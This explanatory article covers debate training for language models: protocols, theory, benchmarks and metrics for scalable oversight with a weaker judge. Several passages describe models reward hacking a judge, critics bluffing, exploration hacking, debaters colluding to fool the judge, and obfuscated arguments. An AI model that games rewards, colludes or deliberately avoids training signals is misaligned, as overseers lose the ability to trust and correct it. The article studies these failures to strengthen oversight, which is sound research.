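# Training language models to debate with reinforcement learning and a weaker judge

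## What it means to train a model to debate

In debate training, two language models, usually copies of the same one, argue in front of a judge, which can be a person or another language model. The judge's verdict sets the reward used to update the debaters' weights, the numbers that determine what a model writes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The hope is that a judge weaker than the debaters can still reward correct answers, because each debater has a reason to point out flaws in the other's case. Most later work was theory, or experiments that didn't change any model's weights. Researchers have only recently trained capable language models this way.

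### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model being trained is called the policy, and it works like a rule that gives every possible output a probability. Developers sample outputs from the policy, give each a numerical reward, and adjust the weights so that highly rewarded outputs become more probable. In debate training, one complete sample, called a rollout, runs from the question through all the arguments to the verdict. In self-play, copies of one model play against each other, so the opponent improves along with the player. The best-known Go and chess programs learned this way.

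All of this requires a numerical reward, which is easy to compute for some tasks. When a model answers a competition mathematics problem, for example, a script compares its final answer with the answer key and gives a fixed reward for a match and zero for anything else. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for this method.

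Most work has no answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post from August 2026, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of code. Tests can show that a program runs, but developers also want maintainable code, and no script measures that. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people to rate such qualities. But people are slow, and a single attempt at a long task can now run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On hard enough questions, human raters also can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

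In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model rates the outputs instead of a person. For example, a language model reads a summary of a news article and gives it a score, which serves as the reward. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reported results comparable to human feedback on summarization and dialogue, and showed that developers can take the score directly from an off-the-shelf model during training. RLAIF can therefore provide a reward for tasks whose answers can't be checked, without paying people to rate each output, but the policy can learn to exploit that reward.

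*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as an agent finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical case in which a language model learns to write long explanations because the model that scores it associates length with quality. Even a judge that errs only one time in ten is a problem, because training in effect searches for the cases it gets wrong. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training process counteracts this. Debate might serve that purpose.

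### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to some limit, and a judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner. Training rewards each agent for winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The two agents follow a single line of dispute down to a statement that the judge can assess, instead of listing every consideration about beaches, prices and weather. If both agents are strong, the path they take is evidence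 about all the arguments they left out. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Intuitively, a liar has to keep every part of a false story consistent, including the parts nobody has asked about yet, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. The rules increase this advantage, because one demonstrated flaw is supposed to be enough to win even if the other arguments stand. The rules also don't assign sides, so both agents may give the same answer and neither has to defend a falsehood.

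The 2018 paper concedes that the claim must be tested for each kind of question and each kind of judge. People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and a liar who tells the judge what they want to hear may be hard to beat. The paper also expressed the hope, without showing it to be true, that honesty prevails at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) rightly criticizes the original proposal for mentioning the zero-sum game without formalizing or analyzing it. Besides a small experiment with images, the proposal offered a theorem about computation.

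### What the PSPACE result covers

To see how far a weak judge's supervision could reach, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one model proposes a solution x for H to check, H can also answer the questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. The answer to such a question q is yes if H accepts some x, written ∃x H(q, x).

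Debate adds an opponent. The first debater picks x, and the second picks a reply y to make H reject. The first can guarantee a win only if some x makes H accept whatever the reply: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Every further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof is only two sentences long because computer scientists already knew how to write any PSPACE problem as an alternating formula of this kind. Most of them believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

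For example, suppose a debater claims there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't count all the primes. The rules require the debater to say how many of the 169 are below 500. If it gives the true figure, 95, it is committed to 74 in the upper half, where there are only 73. The opponent points to the upper half, and the debater must then split that range too. At each split, at least one half's count must be wrong, so after about ten splits the dispute is about one number, which the judge tests. Doubling the range adds only one more split, so the judge has little to do even when the range is far too large to count.

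The theorem makes strong assumptions. The designer can choose a judge to suit the problem, the judge applies its rule without error, and the debaters play optimally with no limit on their computing power. The prime example depends on that last assumption, because the opponent can point to the false half only if it knows the true counts. Randomness is also a problem. In a simulation with noise, a liar can choose noise that looks plausible at each step but adds up to a very improbable result. Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only."

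Later theory has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) considers protocols that limit the debaters' computing time, and shows that where such a protocol exists for a problem, the debater on the correct side still has the higher expected payoff. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that for problems debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits of the transcript the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Even so, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider it unclear whether debate works for debaters with limited computing power, partly because a debater might win with an obfuscated argument, a false one whose flaw neither side has enough computing power to find.

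### One debate, from question to reward

Recent training experiments tend to use a form of debate in which only one debater, the proposer, gives an answer, and the other, the critic, responds to it. In an invented example, the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6.

The proposer counts 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. Some numbers are in both groups, so it subtracts the four multiples of 24 and answers 37. This reads well, and a small language model acting as judge might accept it. The critic then writes that 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but is not a multiple of 24, so the solution has counted it twice. The overlap is the eight multiples of 12, so the answer should be 33. The judge only needs to check one fact about the number 12 to see that the proposer is wrong.

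In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the Google DeepMind post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) turn the verdict into a number by sampling the judge eight times and averaging the votes. If two of the eight votes accept the answer 37, the proposer receives 0.25 and the critic receives 0.75.

In another rollout on the same question, the proposer subtracts the multiples of 12 and answers 33. The critic earns reward only when the judge rejects the answer, so it falsely claims that the solution leaves out 100. The judge identifies 100 as the twenty-fifth multiple of 4, which the solution already counts, and seven of eight votes accept the answer. The proposer gets a reward of 0.875 and the critic gets 0.125. The weight update then makes the second solution more likely and the first less likely. For the critic, it favors the counterexample over the false claim.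 If both roles share one set of weights, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the same model learns all of this.

This training used no answer key. Kenton and colleagues have reference answers for their mathematics problems, but in debate training they use them only to measure the results, because the method is meant for tasks that have no reference answers. As a result, nothing outside the judge corrects its mistakes. If the critic's bluff about 100 had won six votes, the same update would have trained the proposer to avoid a correct solution and the critic to bluff more.

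### Other things called debate

Much of the research called "debate" doesn't train the models. In one kind, two models argue, a judge reads the arguments, and researchers test whether this makes the judge more accurate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five such experiments with 507 people, on scientific and technological developments that most of the public knows little about. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker language models gave mixed results as judges. In runs where the researchers planted no prior belief in the judge, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

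A judge's accuracy with debaters that haven't been trained against it indicates only how good the reward would be at the start of training. Thousands of updates change the debaters, and the judge's accuracy may rise or fall as a result.

These studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge with no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) set up consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. The consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time, and it gets twice a debater's length limits so the judge sees the same amount of argument in each round. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, human accuracy was about the same before consultancy (51%) as after (49%).

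Debate can beat consultancy just because the judge hears both sides, so *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds a stricter comparison called double consultancy. The judge reads a case for each answer, but neither advocate sees the other's case. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy must therefore come from refutation. In training experiments, the natural counterpart is plain RLAIF, where a lone proposer picks its own answer and the judge rewards it without hearing from a critic.

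Cooperative discussion among models is also called debate. Several models, or several samples from one model, read each other's answers, revise their own and settle on a result. The models do not compete, and there is usually no weaker judge whose errors they could exploit. According to Kenton and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that this kind of discussion did no better on reasoning problems than a majority vote over the same number of responses.

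### Why the players need training, and what developers keep afterwards

The theory assumes that both players play well. If someone prompts two ordinary chat models to debate, the critic may overlook the flaw or agree with a wrong answer, and then the PSPACE result does not apply. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Buhl and colleagues account for this in their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. They claim honesty only near the equilibrium of the game, so a developer would first have to show that training got close to it.

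Training may not produce honest debaters. Irving and colleagues worried that it could cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training cannot reinforce them, and they say nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the verdict gives accurate information only if both models try as hard as they can to win. They want to start debate training with models that don't collude, because two already misaligned models could work together to fool the judge.

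*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes debate training as reinforcement learning via self-play on a zero-sum game, and notes how well this method worked for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. Self-play also matches each player with an opponent of similar skill, so the difficulty rises as the model improves. But debate is harder to score than Go, where fixed rules determine the winner. Every debate needs a judge, whom the debaters may mislead, and human judges can assess only a small number of debates. The 2018 paper already suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, and most current experiments use a language model as the judge, which brings back the reward hacking that debate was supposed to contain.

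The debate itself may be unnecessary once training is over. Irving and colleagues noted that at test time one can stop as soon as the agents have stated their answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise keep only the proposer's first response. They see the critic's purpose as making the training signal accurate, and they will accept a critic that lies, provided that the proposer's answers are correct and aligned. A developer who takes this view will care most about proposer accuracy, the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, and will care about the judge's accuracy mainly because it affects the reward.

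Buhl and colleagues would continue the debates during deployment because they worry that a model may stop playing its best strategy once the questions differ from those in training. Every answer the deployed system gives would remain subject to debate, and developers would retrain the system at regular intervals on the same reward. The plan is for a setting where a few bad answers between updates can do only limited damage.

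## Training tasks that stand in for questions nobody can check

Developers want debate training for questions whose answers nobody can check. But if researchers experimented on such questions, they couldn't tell whether the model's answers had become more accurate or only more persuasive. So they use questions with known answers and keep those answers out of the debate training. In the Google DeepMind experiments of 2026, Kenton and colleagues used the reference answers for training only in separate runs. One of these runs used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and showed roughly how much the model could improve with a perfect reward.

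Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, gives the usual reason for starting with tasks that have a clear right answer: if debate can't improve answers on these, it almost certainly won't on vaguer ones. But success in mathematics doesn't show that the method also works on research plans or policy advice.

Known answers are also a problem because a competent judge can often check them without help, which makes the debate unnecessary. Researchers therefore have to put the judge at some disadvantage, and the results depend heavily on which one they choose.

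### Hiding information from the judge

The oldest method is to show the debaters something that the judge can't see. In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to persuade the judge that it showed one digit or another. The judge was a small classifier that saw only the revealed pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels from a debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

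As in the theory, the judge sees a tiny part of the evidence, and two opposing debaters choose which part. But the debaters can only reveal pixels from the image, so they can't invent evidence or make a bad argument sound good, which are the main worries with language models.

The language version of this game usually uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Debate researchers mostly use its science fiction stories, which are about 5,000 tokens long. The debaters read the story, but the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and the debaters' arguments, including any passages they quote. A script marks a quotation as verified if it appears word for word in the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) list the task's advantages: the text settles the questions, the wrong answers are plausible,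 and the researchers control exactly what information the judge lacks.

In QuALITY debates, the debaters have read a story that the judge hasn't, so the task is a poor model of a judge who has all the material but can't follow it. The same 2024 paper points to two awkward results from Khan and colleagues, who had run debates on these stories. Extra rounds didn't make the judge more accurate, which suggests that the debaters gained little by pointing out flaws in each other's answers. Judges who saw only the verified quotations also did better than judges who saw both quotations and arguments. The judges' accuracy may therefore depend largely on the script that verifies quotations, and a person overseeing a superhuman system may have nothing like it.

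Later results support this suspicion. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, double consultancy, where neither advocate sees the other's case, did almost as well as debate on QuALITY. Either the debaters didn't really refute each other, or the judge learned little from their refutations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. So at least some of the benefit came from showing the judge evidence from the passage rather than from testing arguments.

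### Making the judge weaker

The training and best-of-N experiments of 2026 mostly let the judge see the whole problem and rely on a gap in ability between the policy and the judge. In Google DeepMind's runs, the policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge solve the problems itself, it got about 66% right. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it. A company could easily end up in this position if it used last year's model to grade this year's. However, the two models have similar designs and training data, and a person judging a far more capable machine may make quite different mistakes from Flash Lite's.

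Solve rates are also a rough guide to whether a judge needs help. Elasky and colleagues paired stronger debaters with weaker judges and compared debate with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own answer. In one pairing on programming problems, the debater, Qwen3.5-122B, solved 73.7% alone and the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65.2%. Debate made this judge much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another pairing, Qwen3.5-35B was the debater and Qwen3-4B, which solved only 52.0%, was the judge. That gap was wider, but debate made no difference. A better predictor of whether debate helped was whether the critic could classify the proposer's answers more accurately than the judge could. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairings and treat this as a hypothesis.

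Carro and colleagues chose models by their overall standing on public leaderboards. They argue that denying the judge a single advantage, such as a text or a tool, leaves out other differences between strong and weak models, including skill at persuasion. For human judges, they used subject matter to create the gap between debater and judge. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). This gap is more natural than one made by hiding a story, but it is mainly a gap in knowledge. Human judges are also too slow to supply the many thousands of rewards that reinforcement learning needs.

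Researchers can also weaken a judge by not letting it write out its reasoning before it answers. For some of their 2026 runs, Kenton and colleagues switched off this chain of thought and limited the judge's visible response to fewer than fifty words. Arcadia Alignment takes the verdict from a single token. Such a judge can hardly solve the problem itself, so it has to rely on the transcript. It still has all of its knowledge, though, and Arcadia Alignment expects that realistic training would use a judge that reasons. Removing the reasoning also doesn't always weaken the judge. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, judges that reasoned step by step were usually no more accurate than judges that answered at once, and some were worse.

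Some experiments limit the debaters' reasoning instead. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent project on mathematics in which the policy could reason for only 768 tokens, and they suspect that its researchers chose the limit because the model could already solve the problems easily. A tight limit makes a capable model fail, which leaves room for improvement. But because the model fails for lack of tokens, it may improve just by learning to be brief. Limiting reasoning also makes critics clumsy. Arcadia Alignment turned off its debaters' hidden reasoning to save money, and its critics often named several supposed flaws and then concluded that they weren't flaws, so the judge had good reason to distrust them by the time they found a real one.

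### Debate's benefit depended on the gap

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues compared several of these gaps directly. It covered nine tasks, each with 128 two-answer questions, and took about five million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. These models are all old now, and nobody trained them to debate for the study.

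Three of the tasks hid a text from the judge but let two strong models quote it in debate: QuALITY; a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; and a version of the graduate-level science test GPQA in which the debaters could read an expert's explanation. On these tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering alone without the text. But every judge, including Gemma 7B, was most accurate when it read the text itself.

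In five tasks, including ordinary GPQA, school mathematics and a synthetic logic test called PrOntoQA, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate again beat consultancy on these tasks, but it barely improved on the judge's unaided answers. GPT-3.5 did slightly better judging a debate than answering alone, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was too small to distinguish from chance. On the ninth task, which had questions about images, debate also wasn't reliably better than the judge answering alone.

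The comparison with consultancy favored debate because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have picked on its own. Judges tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they caught wrong choices much more often, though they also doubted more of the correct ones. For training, this is more encouraging than the overall accuracy figures, because a judge that accepts whatever answer the model picks will reinforce the model's mistakes.

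The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 from PrOntoQA, the judge made its own logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. An experiment counts such cases as judge errors even when the question is at fault.

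### The tasks in use

Newer experiments tend to have the proposer produce its own answer instead of offering two options. Researchers withhold a way of checking the answer from the judge, and what they withhold varies by task.

| Task | What the debaters dispute | What settles it | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Which of two answers fits a story | An answer key | Whether the arguments helped the judge |
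| MATH | A solution to a competition problem | The final answer | Whether the reasoning is sound |
| Problems like those of the AIME, a US mathematics competition | A solution to a harder competition problem | The final answer | Whether the reasoning is sound |
| LiveCodeBench | A program for a coding problem | Test cases | Readability, and bugs the tests miss |
| ARC-AGI-1 | The output grid of a visual puzzle | An exact match with the right grid | The rule that the solver used |
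| miniF2F | A formal proof of a mathematical statement | Lean, a program that checks proofs | How clearly a person could follow the proof |

QuALITY is the only task in which the proposer never writes its own answer. Training on it can make a model better at arguing for an assigned side, but there is no proposer accuracy to improve. The other tasks are closer to what a developer would want from a deployed model. Of these, miniF2F has the most reliable check but is also the furthest from ordinary questions, since few people ask a model for proofs in a formal language.

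Finding questions of the right difficulty is surprisingly hard. A task is saturated when the models already do so well on it that they have little room to improve. If the proposer solves 97% of the problems before training, for example, training can add at most three points, and random variation between runs can hide a difference that small. A task can also be saturated for the judge. If the judge already grades nearly every solution correctly by itself, plain RLAIF gives almost the same rewards as the answer key. The critic then has few errors to correct, and training with it should produce about the same results as training without it.

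Kenton and colleagues make both complaints about the concurrent project, which used MATH. They chose a private set of problems similar to the AIME so that their policy still had to learn both to solve problems and to criticize solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that most available benchmarks were saturated or had unreliable labels, so they chose 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, which has better test cases than the original CodeContests, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

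Another solution is to pick questions one at a time. Arcadia Alignment took 28 questions from LiveCodeBench, ARC-AGI-1 and miniF2F, and for its main analysis used those that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly less than 60% of the time. Because hand-picked questions might give unusual results, the group repeated the analysis on 30 random questions that the model had solved in some but not all of 50 attempts, and found the same broad pattern. It makes sense to leave out questions that the model never solves, because the judge then has no correct answer to reward.

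Even so, accuracy on two of the three tasks came close to its maximum once the proposer faced a critic and could reply. This makes it hard to interpret the group's main negative result, that optimizing the critic had no measurable benefit. Perhaps a critic doesn't need training, or perhaps the questions were too easy to show the benefit of training one.

### Measuring whether training worked

The proposer's answer can be right or wrong, and the judge can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a correct answer that the judge accepts, and a false negative (FN) is a correct answer that it rejects. A false positive (FP) is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, and a true negative (TN) is a wrong answer that it rejects. The two simplest measures are then:

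Proposer accuracy = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

Judge accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

Proposer accuracy doesn't depend on the verdicts at all, so it can go up while the judge gets worse. Judge accuracy has a different weakness, which an invented example makes clear. Suppose a judge reads 100 answers, of which 75 are correct:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 70 (TP) | 5 (FN) |
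| Answer is wrong | 15 (FP) | 10 (TN) |

The judge is right 80 times, so its accuracy is 80%. But a judge that accepted everything without reading it would still be right 75% of the time. Kenton and colleagues instead use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 means every verdict is wrong. In the example, the numerator is 70 × 10 − 15 × 5 = 625. The denominator is √(85 × 75 × 25 × 15), or about 1,546, so the MCC is 0.40.

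Now suppose that training teaches the proposer to sound more convincing without solving any more problems. The judge accepts 73 of the 75 correct answers and 22 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only from 80% to 76%, but the MCC drops to 0.19. The share of answers accepted, which is roughly the proposer's reward, rises from 85% to 95%. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiments as a fall in MCC during training.

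Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 to deal with the same problem. For correct answers, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and for wrong answers it is 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN). Macro-F1 is the average of the two. In the example it falls from 0.69 to 0.53, so it also shows the change that barely affects accuracy. They chose it because consultancy makes judges more likely to agree with the proposer, and plain accuracy would reward that habit whenever most answers are correct.

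Macro-F1 can mislead too, because it tends to be higher for judges that use both verdicts about equally. If half the answers are correct, a judge that flips a coin has an expected macro-F1 of 0.50, while a judge that accepts 90% of answers at random has one of only about 0.40. The expected MCC is about zero for both, since neither judge has any information about the answers. A comparison based on macro-F1 therefore needs a check that the protocol made the judge better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, and not just less likely to accept answers.

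The last common measure is performance gap recovered, which puts an improvement in proportion to what was possible:

Performance gap recovered = (debate accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − baseline accuracy)

Kenton and colleagues' main experiment compared debate with a baseline, in which the proposer trains with the judge and no critic, and a ceiling, RLVR, in which the answer key supplies the reward. The proposer's peak accuracy was 72.63% for the baseline, 74.74% for debate and 77.30% for RLVR. Debate therefore recovered 2.11 of the 4.67 points between the baseline and RLVR, or 45%.

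That percentage makes a two-point gain sound larger. When the gap is small, a little noise in any of the three figures changes the ratio a lot, and the RLVR figure comes from a single training run. The calculation also uses each run's best point in training, which the researchers could find only by consulting the answer key. In real use, they would have no answer key to help them decide when to stop. Kenton and colleagues therefore put more weight on whether accuracy holds up as training continues.

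### Tasks without an answer key

Even the best mathematics problems differ from the questions that debate is meant for. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, the judge must decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with a mistake in it can still end in the right number. A critic that exposes the mistake therefore hasn't shown that the answer is wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself. This removes part of debate's supposed advantage, that checking one flaw is easier than finding the answer. But mathematics problems do have objectively correct answers. Where correctness is partly a matter of judgment, it may be much harder to tell a flattering or merely plausible argument from a good one.

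For such tasks, a second judge could stand in for the answer key. It would be stronger than the judge that assigns the rewards, and the debaters would never train against it. If the reward rose while the second judge's scores stayed flat or fell, the debaters would probably be exploiting the weaker judge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that publishes lists of open research problems, has called for something similar. In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, it asks for ways to detect when a reward model's judgments disagree with hold-out evaluations.

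This plan could fail because a stronger model may be susceptible to the same tricks. Two judges trained on similar data could both score confident answers too highly, and they would then agree even as accuracy fell. Researchers could test for this on mathematics problems by comparing the held-out judge's scores with the answer key throughout a training run. If the scores didn't reflect a decline in accuracy there, they would be hard to trust on tasks that have no key.

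AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* still recommends hiding information from the judge as a stand-in for human limits, and suggests tests where the judge doesn't see everything an agent did. Such tests are closer to real oversight than hiding a short story, because nobody can read every step of a long software project. AISI also wants a dataset of questions on which a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument, meaning one whose flaw is too hard to find. Success on the AIME is weak evidence about this danger, because a wrong solution to a competition problem usually contains a step that a good critic can find.

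AISI also asks for realistic alignment problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. Such problems would be less likely to become too easy when the next model is released. It proposes a benchmark for judging research advice, and wants evidence that scores don't simply follow the general progress that comes from more computing power and training on checkable tasks. Otherwise a rising score might only show that the model had become more capable.

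These experiments are also expensive. In Arcadia Alignment's setup, sampling the full set of solutions, critiques and rebuttals took 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost about $500 per question, before any training. AISI notes that oversight methods often need very large models to show an effect, and that even with frontier models, researchers have struggled to show gains from debates longer than two turns. It asks for settings where a weak signal can supervise a more capable student that is still small enough for researchers to run many experiments.

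## Turn order, positions and rewards

A debate protocol sets the rules of the game and how the verdict becomes a reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) requires the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly at every equilibrium of the game. A protocol fails this standard if it has even one equilibrium in which debaters win with false answers, because training could reach that equilibrium.

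Researchers have tried quite different debate rules. For example, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues gave each of two debaters an answer to defend and had them write their arguments at the same time.

| Protocol | Who picks the positions | Answers in dispute | Order of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Both debaters | Two, possibly the same | Answers, then alternating statements |
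| Khan and colleagues | The researchers | Two | Simultaneous arguments over several rounds |
| Elasky and colleagues | Both debaters; the critic may agree with the proposer | One | Answer, the critic's stance, then two simultaneous rounds |
| Kenton and colleagues | The proposer; the critic's reward sets it against the answer | One | Answer, critique and sometimes a rebuttal |

### Assigned or chosen positions

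Assigning positions guarantees a disagreement and is a convenient way to test a judge. In their experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues assigned one player to be the liar. If the honest player beats every liar, a player who could choose would do best by being honest.

If debaters are assigned answers and one answer is wrong, the debater defending it can earn reward only by convincing the judge of something false. In self-play, both debaters share the same weights, so about half of the model's training consists of arguing for wrong answers. Irving and colleagues let both players choose their answers partly because they didn't want to train agents explicitly for deception.

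Letting debaters choose their side removes the obligation to lie, but a debater will still lie if lying wins. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argues that developers can let even a scheming model, one that secretly works against them, choose its own side, as long as they train it to be as convincing as possible. That works if correct answers are easier to argue for than incorrect ones. If the judge finds a popular misconception more believable than the truth, training will favor the misconception.

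Debaters who choose their own answers also have to stick to them. In the vacation debate from the 2018 paper, Alice would lose if she switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, since Bob only had to beat Alaska. In the digit experiment, the judge was 88.9% accurate with six pixels and 85.2% accurate with four when the liar had to name a false digit before the first pixel. When the liar could leave the digit open and win on any mistake by the judge, the honest player won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

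### One answer or two

If both debaters can choose their answers, they will often choose the same one, since they are usually copies of one model. If the model solves 70% of the problems, two independent attempts will both be correct on at least 49% of them, and on more if some problems are much easier than others.

When both debaters have the right answer, the judge still has to pick a winner. If the debaters agree, the verdict is close to random. If they compete to win, they have to argue about something else, such as the wording or a skipped step that doesn't affect the result, and the reward trains the model to quibble. In both cases, the reward carries no information about correctness.

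The problem is worse when both debaters make the same mistake. A debater that points out the error in its opponent's answer also discredits its own, so neither has much incentive to mention it.

The proposer-critic format avoids both problems because only one answer is in dispute. The critic doesn't need its own answer, and it gains by exposing a mistake even if it would have made the same one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) studies a formal version in which a proposer labels an example and a responder tries to falsify the label. If both debaters know the rule the verifier applies, the proposer always does best by giving the true label, with arguments the responder can't refute. A language model judge has no such fixed, correct rule.

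The disadvantage of requiring the critic to oppose the proposer is that it must argue against correct answers too. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposer, so both can win or both can lose, but they used untrained debaters. In training, a reward that both sides can collect encourages collusion. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when they seem honest, but worried that the agents would tell consistent lies. There is also a little evidence against making the game less competitive. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, the results were similar to or worse than training with no critic.

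They also tested whether comparing two answers makes a judge harder to fool. The judge saw two solutions and picked the one it thought was better, which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. They hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one beside it less convincing. Instead, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. This suggests that showing the judge a second answer gives little protection by itself, though the setup wasn't a debate, since nobody criticized either solution.

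### Turn order and rebuttals

When debaters alternate, the last speaker can make a claim that nobody answers, and critics can learn to exploit this. Moving second also helped the honest player in the digit game. With four pixels and a liar that didn't have to commit to a digit, the honest player won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. When the liar had to commit, the gap shrank to about three percentage points (83.8% and 86.7%).

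Irving and colleagues suggest three ways to offset an advantage from turn order. The debaters could speak at the same time, each seeing only the earlier rounds. They could debate the same question twice with the order reversed, which doubles the judge's reading. Or the judge could give one side extra points, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5 points to make up for moving later.

These remedies suit two debaters with the same job better than a proposer and a critic, because the critic has nothing to attack until the proposer has answered. A fixed bonus wouldn't help in training either, since it raises the reward for everything a debater might write by the same amount and so doesn't change which speeches training favors. Making the speeches after the answer simultaneous, as Elasky and colleagues do, does work, but then neither debater can respond to a new point until the next round,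 and neither can respond to points made in the final round.

The other option, giving the proposer a rebuttal, seems to add little at answer time. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judge did about as well, so nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening position. They didn't test whether rebuttals help in training, where expecting a reply might discourage the critic from bluffing.

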